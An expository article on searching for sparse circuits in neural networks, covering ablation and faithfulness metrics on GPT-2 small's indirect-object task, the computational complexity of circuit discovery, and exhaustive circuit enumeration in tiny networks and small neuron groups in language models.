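# Sampling-Based Search for Sparse Circuits in Neural Networks

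## Circuits, ablation and the measurement of faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Much of it concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that reproduces a chosen behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence, when researchers switch off the rest of the network. Circuits are appealing because a person can follow a few hundred connections, but not several hundred thousand. Finding a circuit is a search problem. A person or an algorithm must decide which parts to keep, and then needs a way to measure whether those parts reproduce the behaviour.

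Most of this research returns to a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). In the sentence "When Amy and Laura got a snack at the house ...", the next word should be "Amy", the indirect object, rather than "Laura", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task for *Interpretability in the Wild* because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model rated the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

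### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Each of these components reads its input from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so later layers can use the output of any earlier layer.

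*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised this view of transformers. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can separate it into the contributions of individual components. A head in layer 9, for example, reads the embedding plus the output of every head and MLP in earlier layers. Treating each contribution as an edge turns the model into a computational graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLPs, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node's input, often skipping several layers.

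GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges under the usual convention, which gives each head three separate inputs: the query (roughly, what the head searches for), the key (what each token offers for matching) and the value (what the head copies once it finds a match). Each source that feeds a head therefore counts as three edges. A head in the first layer has one source, the embedding. A head in the second layer has 14 (the embedding, 12 heads and an MLP), and a head in the last layer has 144. Summed over all heads and their three inputs, that makes 31,320 edges. The MLPs, which also receive input from the heads in their own layer, add 1,014, and the output node, which receives input from every earlier component, adds 157. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total.

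The same count gives 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with 16 layers of 32 heads, which matches the figure in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026). The total grows roughly with the square of the number of heads in the whole model and depends very little on the number of parameters. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 2,235,025 edges, while Llama-3-8B, more than five times its size, has 1,592,881.

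### Switching an edge off

To ablate a component is to switch it off by replacing its value with something uninformative. This requires a second prompt, the corrupted input, that lacks the decisive information. In the example, Wu and Barez replace the second "Laura" with "Nicholas", so that a third person decides to give the snack away and nothing in the prompt favours Amy over Laura as the recipient.

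The test of a circuit takes two forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model on its input. The first run is on the corrupted input and stores the output of every node. The second is on the original prompt, except that each node v receives a mixture:

input to v = Σ [ k·z + (1 − k)·z′ ]

The sum runs over all edges that lead into v. For each edge, z is the source node's output in the current run, z′ is its stored output on the corrupted input, and k is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The k's together form a mask. The model runs normally on the original prompt when every k is 1, and behaves exactly as it does on the corrupted prompt when every k is 0.

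Hanna and colleagues point out that z can differ from the node's output in an undisturbed run, because it reflects any corruption in the inputs to upstream nodes. A kept edge therefore passes on clean information only if it lies on an unbroken path from the input. Suppose the circuit keeps the edge from head A to head B but drops every edge into A. Then A produces the same output as it did on the corrupted input, and B receives the same vector whether or not the circuit includes the edge between them. This is why Hanna and colleagues delete any node left without incoming or outgoing edges before they score a circuit.

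Ablating an edge is also more precise than ablating a node, because head A's output can reach B clean and C corrupted in the same run. A test that keeps every outgoing edge of a chosen node is far more lenient than an edge-level test. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this leniency can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

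### What to put in place of the missing value

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so removing it can break computations unrelated to the task, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced each head's output with its mean over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share.

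The result of a mean ablation depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names rather than over IOI sentences. One name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, so averaging over those would have retained this fact, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. They averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information tied to a position in the sentence.

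An average of real activations may not be an activation the model ever produces. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore prefer to take the value from a run on another prompt. If the researcher draws that prompt from a distribution, such as the same template with three random names, this is resampling. If the prompt is a fixed twin of the original, like the Nicholas sentence, it is a counterfactual replacement. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters a little. A resampled prompt changes all the names, whereas the twin changes only one word, so any edge that has the same value on both prompts can be removed without affecting the output. Researchers can also use a constant vector, chosen by gradient descent to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

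None of these ablations is neutral, and the choice among them can change which circuit one finds. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that the choice depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. If the IOI circuit should include the components that determine that a name comes next, zero ablation is appropriate because it destroys that information too. If the circuit should explain only which name comes next, given that it will be a name, mean ablation is appropriate.

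The counterfactual prompt shapes the task just as much. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keep the options, so that the surviving edges are those that connect the question to the options. They say that changing only the option labels, for example from letters to numbers, makes the search return mostly edges that match labels.

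### Scoring a circuit

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, here the logit of "Amy" minus the logit of "Laura", which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If a component only makes names in general more likely, it raises both logits and its effect cancels out, so the measure suits the question of how the model chooses between two names. Conmy and colleagues mostly use a broader measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the circuit's whole probability distribution with the full model's.

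A raw logit difference means little without something to compare it with, so researchers rescale it. Write m(C) for the circuit's logit difference, m(M) for the full model's on the original prompts and m(∅) for the corrupted baseline, the result when every edge is ablated. The normalized faithfulness score is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

On 1,000 IOI sentences, Hanna and colleagues measured baseline logit differences for GPT-2 small of 3.80 with the full model and 0.03 with the corrupted input. A difference of 3.80 makes the right name about 45 times as probable as the wrong one, while 0.03 makes the two almost equally probable. A circuit that reached 3.00 would score (3.00 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 2.97 / 3.77, or 0.79. To reach 0.85, the target Hanna and colleagues set, it would need a logit difference of 3.23.

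The same score of 0.79 can mean something quite different on another task. Hanna and colleagues also tested prompts such as "The nurse said that", where the model favours "she", and corrupted them by replacing the profession with "man". The baselines are 0.88 for the original prompts and −3.22 for the corrupted ones, because the corruption reverses the preference. A circuit with no preference between the pronouns would therefore score 3.22 / 4.10, or 0.79. The IOI circuit with this score makes the right name about 20 times as probable as the wrong one, whereas the pronoun circuit has only removed the reversed preference, without recovering the bias it was supposed to explain. Interpreting a faithfulness score therefore requires knowing the corrupted baseline from which it is measured.

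The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit that leaves out the components working against the right answer can outperform the full model. For example, at a logit difference of 4.50 the IOI score would be 1.19. Whether that is good depends on the aim. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help a model perform and for finding every part that matters, helpful or harmful. The second aim seems right for explaining the model, and by that standard 1.19 is as far off as 0.81. The score is also unstable when the two baselines are nearly equal, because the denominator approaches zero. This is common on single prompts, and Wu and Barez propose a bounded variant, normalized deviation faithfulness, to deal with it.

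### Completeness and minimality

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, some use this to steer attention away from it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. With all the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, with no baseline subtracted. They left all the MLPs active, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer.

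*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that knocking out all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads, which had played little part before, took over the copying. A circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful and still omit these backup heads, which the model can use for the task.

Suppose a model contains two identical, separate sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either of them does. One sub-circuit alone is faithful, but it omits the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, which means that the circuit C and the full model M should stay similar when the same nodes are removed from both. If F is the average logit difference, the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of nodes in C. In the example, let K be the sub-circuit that was found. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit,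 but the model still answers correctly using the other sub-circuit, so the gap is large.

Minimality requires that a circuit contain no superfluous nodes. For each node v, there must be some set of nodes K such that removing v makes a real difference once K has been removed. The definition includes K because circuits can be redundant. In the toy case, no single node matters while the other sub-circuit is intact, so that sub-circuit has to be removed first.

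The IOI circuit passed the minimality test, though for some heads the difference was as little as 1% of the original logit difference. It did worse on completeness. Checking every K is infeasible for 26 heads spread over several token positions, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and a greedy procedure that built K node by node to make the gap as large as possible. Random sets and whole groups produced small gaps, but the greedy procedure found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference, which showed that a careful manual analysis of one small task had still missed something.

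Completeness is still the neglected criterion. Mueller and colleagues say it can't be computed tractably without already knowing the true circuit. One substitute is to ablate the circuit and check that the model fails, but they consider this weak evidence because it is easy to ruin a model's performance without ablating all the relevant parts. Automated methods therefore mostly optimise faithfulness and size, which they can measure, and use the number of edges as a proxy for minimality.

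### The search problem

Researchers handle the trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness in two ways. Some fix a faithfulness target and look for the smallest circuit that meets it. Hanna and colleagues do this when they compare tasks, taking for each the smallest circuit they found with a score of at least 0.85. Others fix an edge budget N and look for the most faithful circuit with N edges. Wu and Barez do this, with budgets from 50 to 2,000 edges for IOI. In GPT-2 small, a budget of 1,000 edges is 3.1% of the graph, a sparsity of 96.9%. If the aim is to match the model rather than beat it, the most faithful circuit is the one with the score closest to 1.

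Neither version can be solved simply by adding edges until the score is high enough. GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the correct name's logit, so adding edges to a circuit can lower its score. Components can also compensate for one another, so the value of an edge depends on which other edges are present.

### Two things called sampling

One approach is to sample subgraphs, which means drawing several candidate circuits, scoring each and keeping the best. Wu and Barez get their candidates by running a search on several rewordings of a prompt, each of which yields a somewhat different circuit.

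Sampling can also mean sampling inputs, or testing one circuit on many prompts. A circuit's faithfulness on IOI is an average over all possible IOI sentences, and nobody can run them all, so researchers estimate it on a finite set. When Hanna and colleagues moved to larger models, they cut their test to 100 examples per task because computing faithfulness had become the slowest step.

An average score over a finite set of prompts can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues scored the hand-made IOI circuit on each prompt and found that the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but differed from it on many individual prompts. The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two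 prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a recovery of 85%, while averaging the two ratios gives 288%.

When a method samples several circuits and picks the one that scores best on a small sample of prompts, the winner's score is probably too high, because it won partly by luck on those prompts. An unbiased estimate needs fresh prompts. A capability circuit is supposed to explain the model's behaviour over a whole dataset of similar prompts, so its search involves sampling both circuits and prompts. Scoring ten candidates on 1,000 prompts takes 10,000 forward passes, plus 2,000 for the clean and corrupted baselines. A query circuit explains the answer to one particular prompt, so its score is exact and each further candidate takes one forward pass. But the score covers only that prompt, and a circuit that reproduces the answer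 about Amy and Laura may fail when the names change.

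## Why not every subgraph can be tried

The most direct search would score every possible circuit and keep the best. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a circuit either keeps or drops each one, which gives 2^32,491 subsets, or about 10^9,780. Some of these are duplicates in practice, because edges cut off from the input or the output have no effect, but removing the duplicates still leaves at least 2^31,890 circuits, or about 10^9,600. That is the number of circuits that include all 601 edges running directly from the embedding to each head and MLP, and from each node to the output. None of these circuits are duplicates, because the 601 edges place every other edge on an unbroken path from input to output.

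Limiting the number of edges shrinks the space a great deal, but not enough to test every circuit. There are about 10^1,937 circuits with exactly 1,000 edges. A cluster that runs a million forward passes per second and tests each circuit on a single prompt would take 66 days to test all 5.7 trillion three-edge circuits, and about 1,470 years to test the four-edge circuits. If it had been running since the Big Bang, it would have tested fewer than 10^24 circuits in total.

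There are too many subgraphs to try them all, but this does not mean that the best circuit is hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) warn against that inference in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* and give the minimum spanning tree as a counterexample. Suppose a planner wants to connect 100 towns with the least total length of road. There are 10^196 ways to do it without loops, but the planner can find the best one by going through the possible roads from shortest to longest and building each one unless its two ends are already connected. Finding out whether circuit search has a similar shortcut requires studying the structure of the problem as well as its size.

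### The problem stated exactly

Adolfi and colleagues work with multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of successive layers of neurons. Each neuron sums the weighted outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The final output is rounded to 0 or 1. They define a circuit as a subset of neurons, rather than edges, together with all the connections among those neurons. Deleting the other neurons is equivalent to zero ablation.

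Given a network M, an input x and a size limit u, the basic problem is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x), or to report that none exists. Adolfi and colleagues call such a C a sufficient circuit. Faithfulness here is pass-or-fail, unlike the normalized faithfulness score, which allows partial credit.

The problem has several versions. A local circuit has to match the model on a given input or a finite set of known inputs, while a global circuit has to match it on every possible input. By this definition, a query circuit is local, and so is a capability circuit tested only on a finite dataset, however large.

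The versions also differ in how small the circuit must be. A minimum circuit is the smallest one in the network. A circuit is minimal if removing any set of its neurons breaks the behaviour. If a network contains two separate sufficient circuits, one with three neurons and one with five, both may be minimal, but only the three-neuron circuit can be minimum. Deleting neurons one at a time until no single neuron can be removed does not guarantee even a minimal circuit, because two neurons that cancel each other may be removable only as a pair.

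### How hard each version is

Complexity theory counts an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The local problem is in NP because running a proposed circuit once on x shows whether it works. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

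Global circuits are harder to find, since even checking one is slow. A network with 30 binary input variables has about a billion possible inputs, and the circuit must agree with the model on all of them. The search asks "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs match?" Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and which most researchers believe is larger.

The table gives the results of Adolfi and colleagues for the main versions of the problem. Quasi-minimality, a weaker requirement than minimality, comes up below. In #P, the counting counterpart of NP, the task is to find how many solutions exist.

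| Task | Known inputs (local) | All inputs (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| Find a minimal one of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, within Σp2 |
| Find a minimal one of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal one | polynomial time | open |
| Count the sufficient circuits of at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
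| Find at most k neurons that restore the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard, within Σp2 |

Circuit researchers rarely use zero ablation, but the problem is no easier in the version in the last row, which replaces it. There, the chosen neurons take their values from the original prompt and all the others take theirs from different prompts, much as in the counterfactual tests on GPT-2 small.

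The difference between the two columns matters in practice because an NP-complete problem can be translated efficiently into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT solvers often handle large real-world formulas well, so Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for local circuits. No such efficient translation exists for global circuits unless NP and Σp2 coincide.

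Adolfi and colleagues also use the gap to explain why circuits that look faithful on test prompts can fail on other prompts. They argue that the search solved a local problem, but its users treated the answer as global. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found the same effect on a smaller scale with input features. The experiment looked for the smallest set of features that preserves the decisions of a digit classifier, which reads an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks were enough on 510 held-out images, but the classifier needed fifteen on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Simas could find the second number without testing every image because the classifier was a decision tree, whose branches divide the input space into regions that a program can compare directly.

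### One reduction

A proof of NP-hardness is usually a reduction, a procedure that turns any instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues start from CLIQUE, the problem of deciding, from a list of which pairs of people know each other, whether some k of them all know one another.

Take five people, A to E, and six acquainted pairs: AB, AC, BC, CD, DE and AE. With k = 3 the answer is yes, and the only such group is A, B and C. The recipe builds a network with four layers:

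1. One input neuron, which receives the value 1.
2. One neuron per person, which copies the input.
3. One neuron per pair, with a bias of −1, so that it outputs 1 only if the neurons of both people are present.
4. One output neuron, with a bias of −2, so that it gives 1 only if at least three pair neurons are active.

The full network has 13 neurons. All six pair neurons are active, so it outputs 1. Suppose we want a circuit of at most eight neurons with the same output. It must include the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three pair neurons, since the output needs three active pairs. That leaves room for at most three person neurons, and three people can form three acquainted pairs only if they all know one another. Such a circuit therefore exists exactly when the group exists.

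The same construction works for any number of people and any k, with a size limit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. An efficient algorithm for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore also solve CLIQUE efficiently, which is NP-hard.

### Shallow networks do not help

An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if its difficulty comes from some quantity that stays small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) with respect to a quantity k if an algorithm solves it in f(k)·n^c steps, where n is the input size, c is a constant and f can grow arbitrarily fast. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^k·n steps needs only about 1,000n steps when k = 10. Trying every group of size k takes roughly n^k steps, which is far more because the exponent of n grows with k. This is why going from three edges to four multiplied the imaginary cluster's work by about 8,000.

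Researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems have no FPT algorithm, much as they believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. CLIQUE is W[1]-hard with respect to k. The network in the reduction always has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 1, and the size of the requested circuit depends only on k. An algorithm whose running time grew faster than polynomially only in depth and circuit size would therefore give an FPT algorithm for CLIQUE. So finding sufficient circuits is hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit is tiny.

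Limiting the size of the whole network does help, because n neurons have only 2^n subsets. Small networks can therefore be searched exhaustively. Adolfi and colleagues found that limiting the size of a chosen set of neurons, H, similarly helps with a question close to completeness, whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k neurons from H. The computation required grows exponentially only with the size of H, so if H has 20 neurons, there are at most about a million removals to test.

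### Approximation and random search

Few researchers insist on the smallest circuit, so Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximate answer. They concluded that none of the five can be found in polynomial time for the hard versions of the sufficient-circuit problem.

Two of the five kinds of approximation concern circuit size. An additive approximation may exceed the minimum by a fixed number of neurons. A polynomial-time approximation scheme can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum, say 10% or 1%, but takes longer as the percentage shrinks. The proof against such schemes uses another reduction, from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest people such that every acquainted pair includes at least one of them. Each extra person adds exactly one neuron to the circuit, so a nearly minimum circuit would give a nearly minimum choice of people. Getting within a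 small enough percentage of the minimum is NP-hard for vertex cover.

That proof does not rule out an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the minimum size. In the networks built for the proof, if everyone belongs to at least one pair, the whole network is less than twice the size of its smallest sufficient circuit, so simply keeping the whole network meets this guarantee.

The other three kinds are probabilistic. The first always runs in polynomial time and is wrong on only a small number of instances. The second also always runs in polynomial time, and it answers each instance correctly with high probability. The third is always right, and runs in polynomial time with high probability. A method that draws a fixed number of candidate circuits and keeps the best resembles the second, while one that keeps drawing until a candidate passes resembles the third. Adolfi and colleagues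 rule out all three for the hard problems. They only sketch the proof, which relies on an earlier argument by Wareham and on several widely believed conjectures besides P ≠ NP.

Taken at face value, the theorem means that no efficient sampler can find the smallest circuit in every network, even with high probability. It does not give a failure rate for any particular network. It also does not exclude a method that succeeds on most networks, because the first scheme limits the number of wrong answers, not their share. If a method fails on one network in a million, its number of failures still grows exponentially with network size, because the number of possible networks does.

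Random draws work better when good circuits are more common. In the five-person network, with the input and output neurons fixed, there are 462 ways to choose the other six neurons of an eight-neuron circuit, and only one works. Ten random draws would find it about 2% of the time. With nine neurons, 17 of the 330 possible circuits work, and ten draws succeed about 41% of the time. Counting the sufficient circuits is #P-complete, so nobody can generally compute these odds in advance, and a practical sampler has to estimate them from its draws.

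### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues looked for a weaker requirement that an efficient algorithm could meet. In a minimal circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, meaning that removing it changes the output. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one known breaking point. Formally, it is a circuit C and a neuron v in C such that C(x) = M(x), but C without v gives a different output. C may also contain any number of superfluous neurons.

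The search fixes an order in which neurons would be removed one at a time. The full network works and the empty one fails, so at least one removal must turn a working circuit into a failing one. Binary search finds such a removal by testing the circuit halfway between a known success and a known failure, then repeating on the half that still has a success at one end and a failure at the other.

In the five-person network, suppose the order of removal is D, E, CD, DE, AE, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, and the input and output neurons are never removed. The search first tests the network after five removals, and the network works. It then fails after eight removals and after six. The search stops there because there is no step between five and six. In three tests, it has found the circuit of A, B, C and their three pairs, which fails when A is removed. This happens to be the smallest circuit.

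A different order gives a worse result. If the people are removed first, from A to E, the network fails with five removed, fails with two removed and works with one removed. The search returns everything except A, because removing B as well makes the network fail. That circuit still meets the definition, but it has 12 neurons instead of eight, and the three pair neurons that involve A do nothing.

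The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of components. The same argument applies to edges, using any pass-or-fail test that the full model passes and the empty circuit fails. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the search takes 15 tests. The quality of the result depends on the order in which components are removed, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to remove the least important ones first. Some later algorithms, such as those in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), combine quasi-minimality with formal verification.

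Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of existing search methods. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time if the effect is small. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. These can look convincing because they reproduce the behaviour and contain at least one component that matters, even when they include many unnecessary components.

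### Worst cases and trained networks

All the hardness results concern worst cases. An NP-hardness proof shows that an efficient algorithm must fail on some networks. The networks in these proofs are artificial, with weights chosen to encode a puzzle about acquaintances rather than learned by gradient descent like those of GPT-2 small. The theorems also describe how the required computation grows across an infinite family of networks, not how much a single network such as GPT-2 small requires. They apply most directly to neuron-level circuits, including those inside a transformer's MLP layers, and less directly to graphs whose nodes are whole attention heads.

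Trained networks might therefore have some structure, such as redundancy, that makes the search easy. If a network implements a behaviour several times over, sufficient circuits are more common and a sampler finds one sooner. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but point out that the many circuits then become competing explanations of the same behaviour.

They doubt, however, that trained networks have such helpful structure, and cite experiments in which search methods returned unfaithful or non-minimal circuits, or disagreed with one another. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. A crude method can fail on an easy problem, and nobody knows the size of the smallest faithful circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, so nobody can say how much larger the known circuits are. Their methodological case for worst-case analysis is more persuasive, because no algorithm can rely on helpful structure that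 nobody has identified. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar position on a related problem. Finding the fewest hidden neurons in these networks is NP-hard even with one input and one output, and the paper treats this as a justification for heuristics.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The NP-hardness results mean that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. They do not depend on the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. ETH held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has at most three terms, must grow at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some constant ε > 0, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithms take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, which is less than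 exponential but far more than polynomial. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* noted that the refutation therefore does not settle P versus NP.

The refutation does remove many lower bounds on exact running times. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could solve vertex cover on n vertices in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slightly weaker bound, which still excludes an exponent such as n^0.99, holds under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, proposed by Stearns and Hunt in 1990. The reduction from vertex cover to circuits extends these bounds to finding the smallest sufficient circuit among N neurons. Under ETH, this would have required an exponent proportional to N in the worst case. The exponent may now be somewhat smaller, but not as small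 as N^0.99 if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds.

The W[1]-hardness results rest on a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which the new algorithms do not refute. ETH implies this assumption, but it can hold without ETH. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that, for CLIQUE, ETH had implied that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to k, the size of the group, so no algorithm could do much better than trying all groups. Without ETH, that bound needs a new basis, and Molter describes Szeider's proposal to use a separate hypothesis. FPT ≠ W[1] still implies that no fixed exponent works for every k.

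A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily make circuit search faster. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation yields subexponential algorithms for vertex cover and similar problems, but it's unclear whether it does so for problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural translation of the latter problems into 3-SAT needs on the order of n log n variables, and the extra log n factor cancels the gain. A general translation of circuit search has a similar overhead, because the formula has to represent each neuron's numerical value as well as whether the neuron is in the circuit.

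The gain also does not appear at any practical size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that, for the family of algorithms it analyses, the new approach does not beat the best older ones on general 3-SAT until a formula has about 2^6,000 variables. By comparison, GPT-2 small has about 2^15 edges.

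## Trying every subset in small networks and small neuron groups

Exhaustive search is practical when there are only a dozen or so components to choose from. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and each takes one forward pass to test. Some researchers train a network with only a few neurons, while others search within a small group of components from an ordinary language model. Either way, the search finds every working circuit among those components, including the smallest, whereas sampling finds only the smallest circuit that happened to be drawn. It also shows how many alternatives there are.

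### Every circuit in a network that computes XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny multi-layer perceptrons on logic gates such as exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each network has two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons and one output per gate. With k = 3 and a single gate, it has 18 edges and therefore 2^18 = 262,144 subsets of edges. Many of these subsets differ only in edges that aren't on any path from an input to the output. Without such edges, each first-layer neuron is either absent or connected to at least one of the two inputs (three ways) and at least one of the three second-layer neurons (seven ways). Each first-layer neuron therefore has 1 + 3 × 7 = 22 possible states. Excluding the empty circuit, the network has 22³ − 1 = 10,647 distinct circuits.

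Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit and kept those with zero error, meaning they gave the same answer as the full network on every input. In their main XOR example, 85 circuits passed, fewer than 1% of the candidates.

They then tried to interpret each of these circuits as an arrangement of logic gates. An interpretation assigns each neuron a gate and a threshold. Activations above the threshold count as 1 and those below it as 0, and the interpretation is valid if every neuron's values match its gate's output on every input. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

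One neuron can be interpreted as several different gates, depending on where the threshold is set. In another of their XOR networks, a first-layer neuron has its highest activation when both inputs are 0 and its lowest when both are 1. If the threshold is −0.003, only the case of two 1s falls below it and the neuron computes "not both" (NAND), but if it is 0.321, only the case of two 0s lies above it and the neuron computes "neither" (NOR). A second neuron in that layer has the same ambiguity, and one circuit containing both neurons has 24 valid interpretations. The first neuron is NAND and the second is NOR in 12 of them, and the reverse is true in the other 12.

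The total overstates how much the interpretations differ. Some of the 24 differ only in whether a later neuron computes the OR of NAND and NOR or copies NAND. These two functions always give the same output, because NAND is true whenever NOR is. Swapping the roles of the two first-layer neurons is a more serious difference, because it changes what each neuron represents.

This network had 59 zero-error circuits, with 114,230 interpretations in total. Across all networks of this size, the averages were 52.3 circuits and about 107,000 interpretations. Adding random noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations to 285,000. The counts stayed about the same when Méloux and colleagues trained the networks more thoroughly, tightening the required loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶. They also found several explanations in untrained networks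 that happened to compute a gate.

The number of circuits grew with layer width. For the wider networks, Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits above a minimum sparsity, so those counts are lower bounds. In a test on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, they found 3,209 circuits.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tested each candidate by replacing a neuron's activation with its value on another input and checking that the output changed as it should under the algorithm. For just two candidate XOR algorithms, they found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network's neurons that passed this test perfectly.

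### Twelve neurons in a language model

These networks were built so that every subset could be tried, so they may have more spare capacity for their task than a language model has for any one of its tasks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied the same question in trained language models, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Given a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar", but after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether removing only four of its neurons, or a completely different set, would also have changed the answer.

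Neurons are a reasonable unit for this kind of question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into interpretable parts.

Yavuz used three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each question takes two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, the bridge, and from Simba to Scar. The models could recall almost all the individual facts but could combine them on only about half of the 20 questions. For each model, Yavuz kept the questions it answered correctly with the answer scoring far enough above the bridge, which left 11 each for Qwen and Llama and 10 for Gemma.

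Yavuz ran the model on the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", stored the values of the chosen neurons at the last token, and inserted them at the last token of the two-step question. The rest of the model ran normally, whereas the faithfulness tests on GPT-2 small ablate everything outside the circuit. Here a subset is sufficient if overwriting it alone changes the answer.

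The measure is again a logit difference, here called the margin m: the logit of "Scar" minus that of "Simba". If m₀ is the margin without any intervention and m(S) is the margin after overwriting the subset S, the effect of S is

Δ(S) = m₀ − m(S)

The answer flips when Δ(S) is greater than m₀, because "Simba" then has the higher logit. An exact tie does not count as a flip. For example, if the margin is 3 logits, a subset that lowers it by 3.1 flips the answer, but one that lowers it by 2.9 does not.

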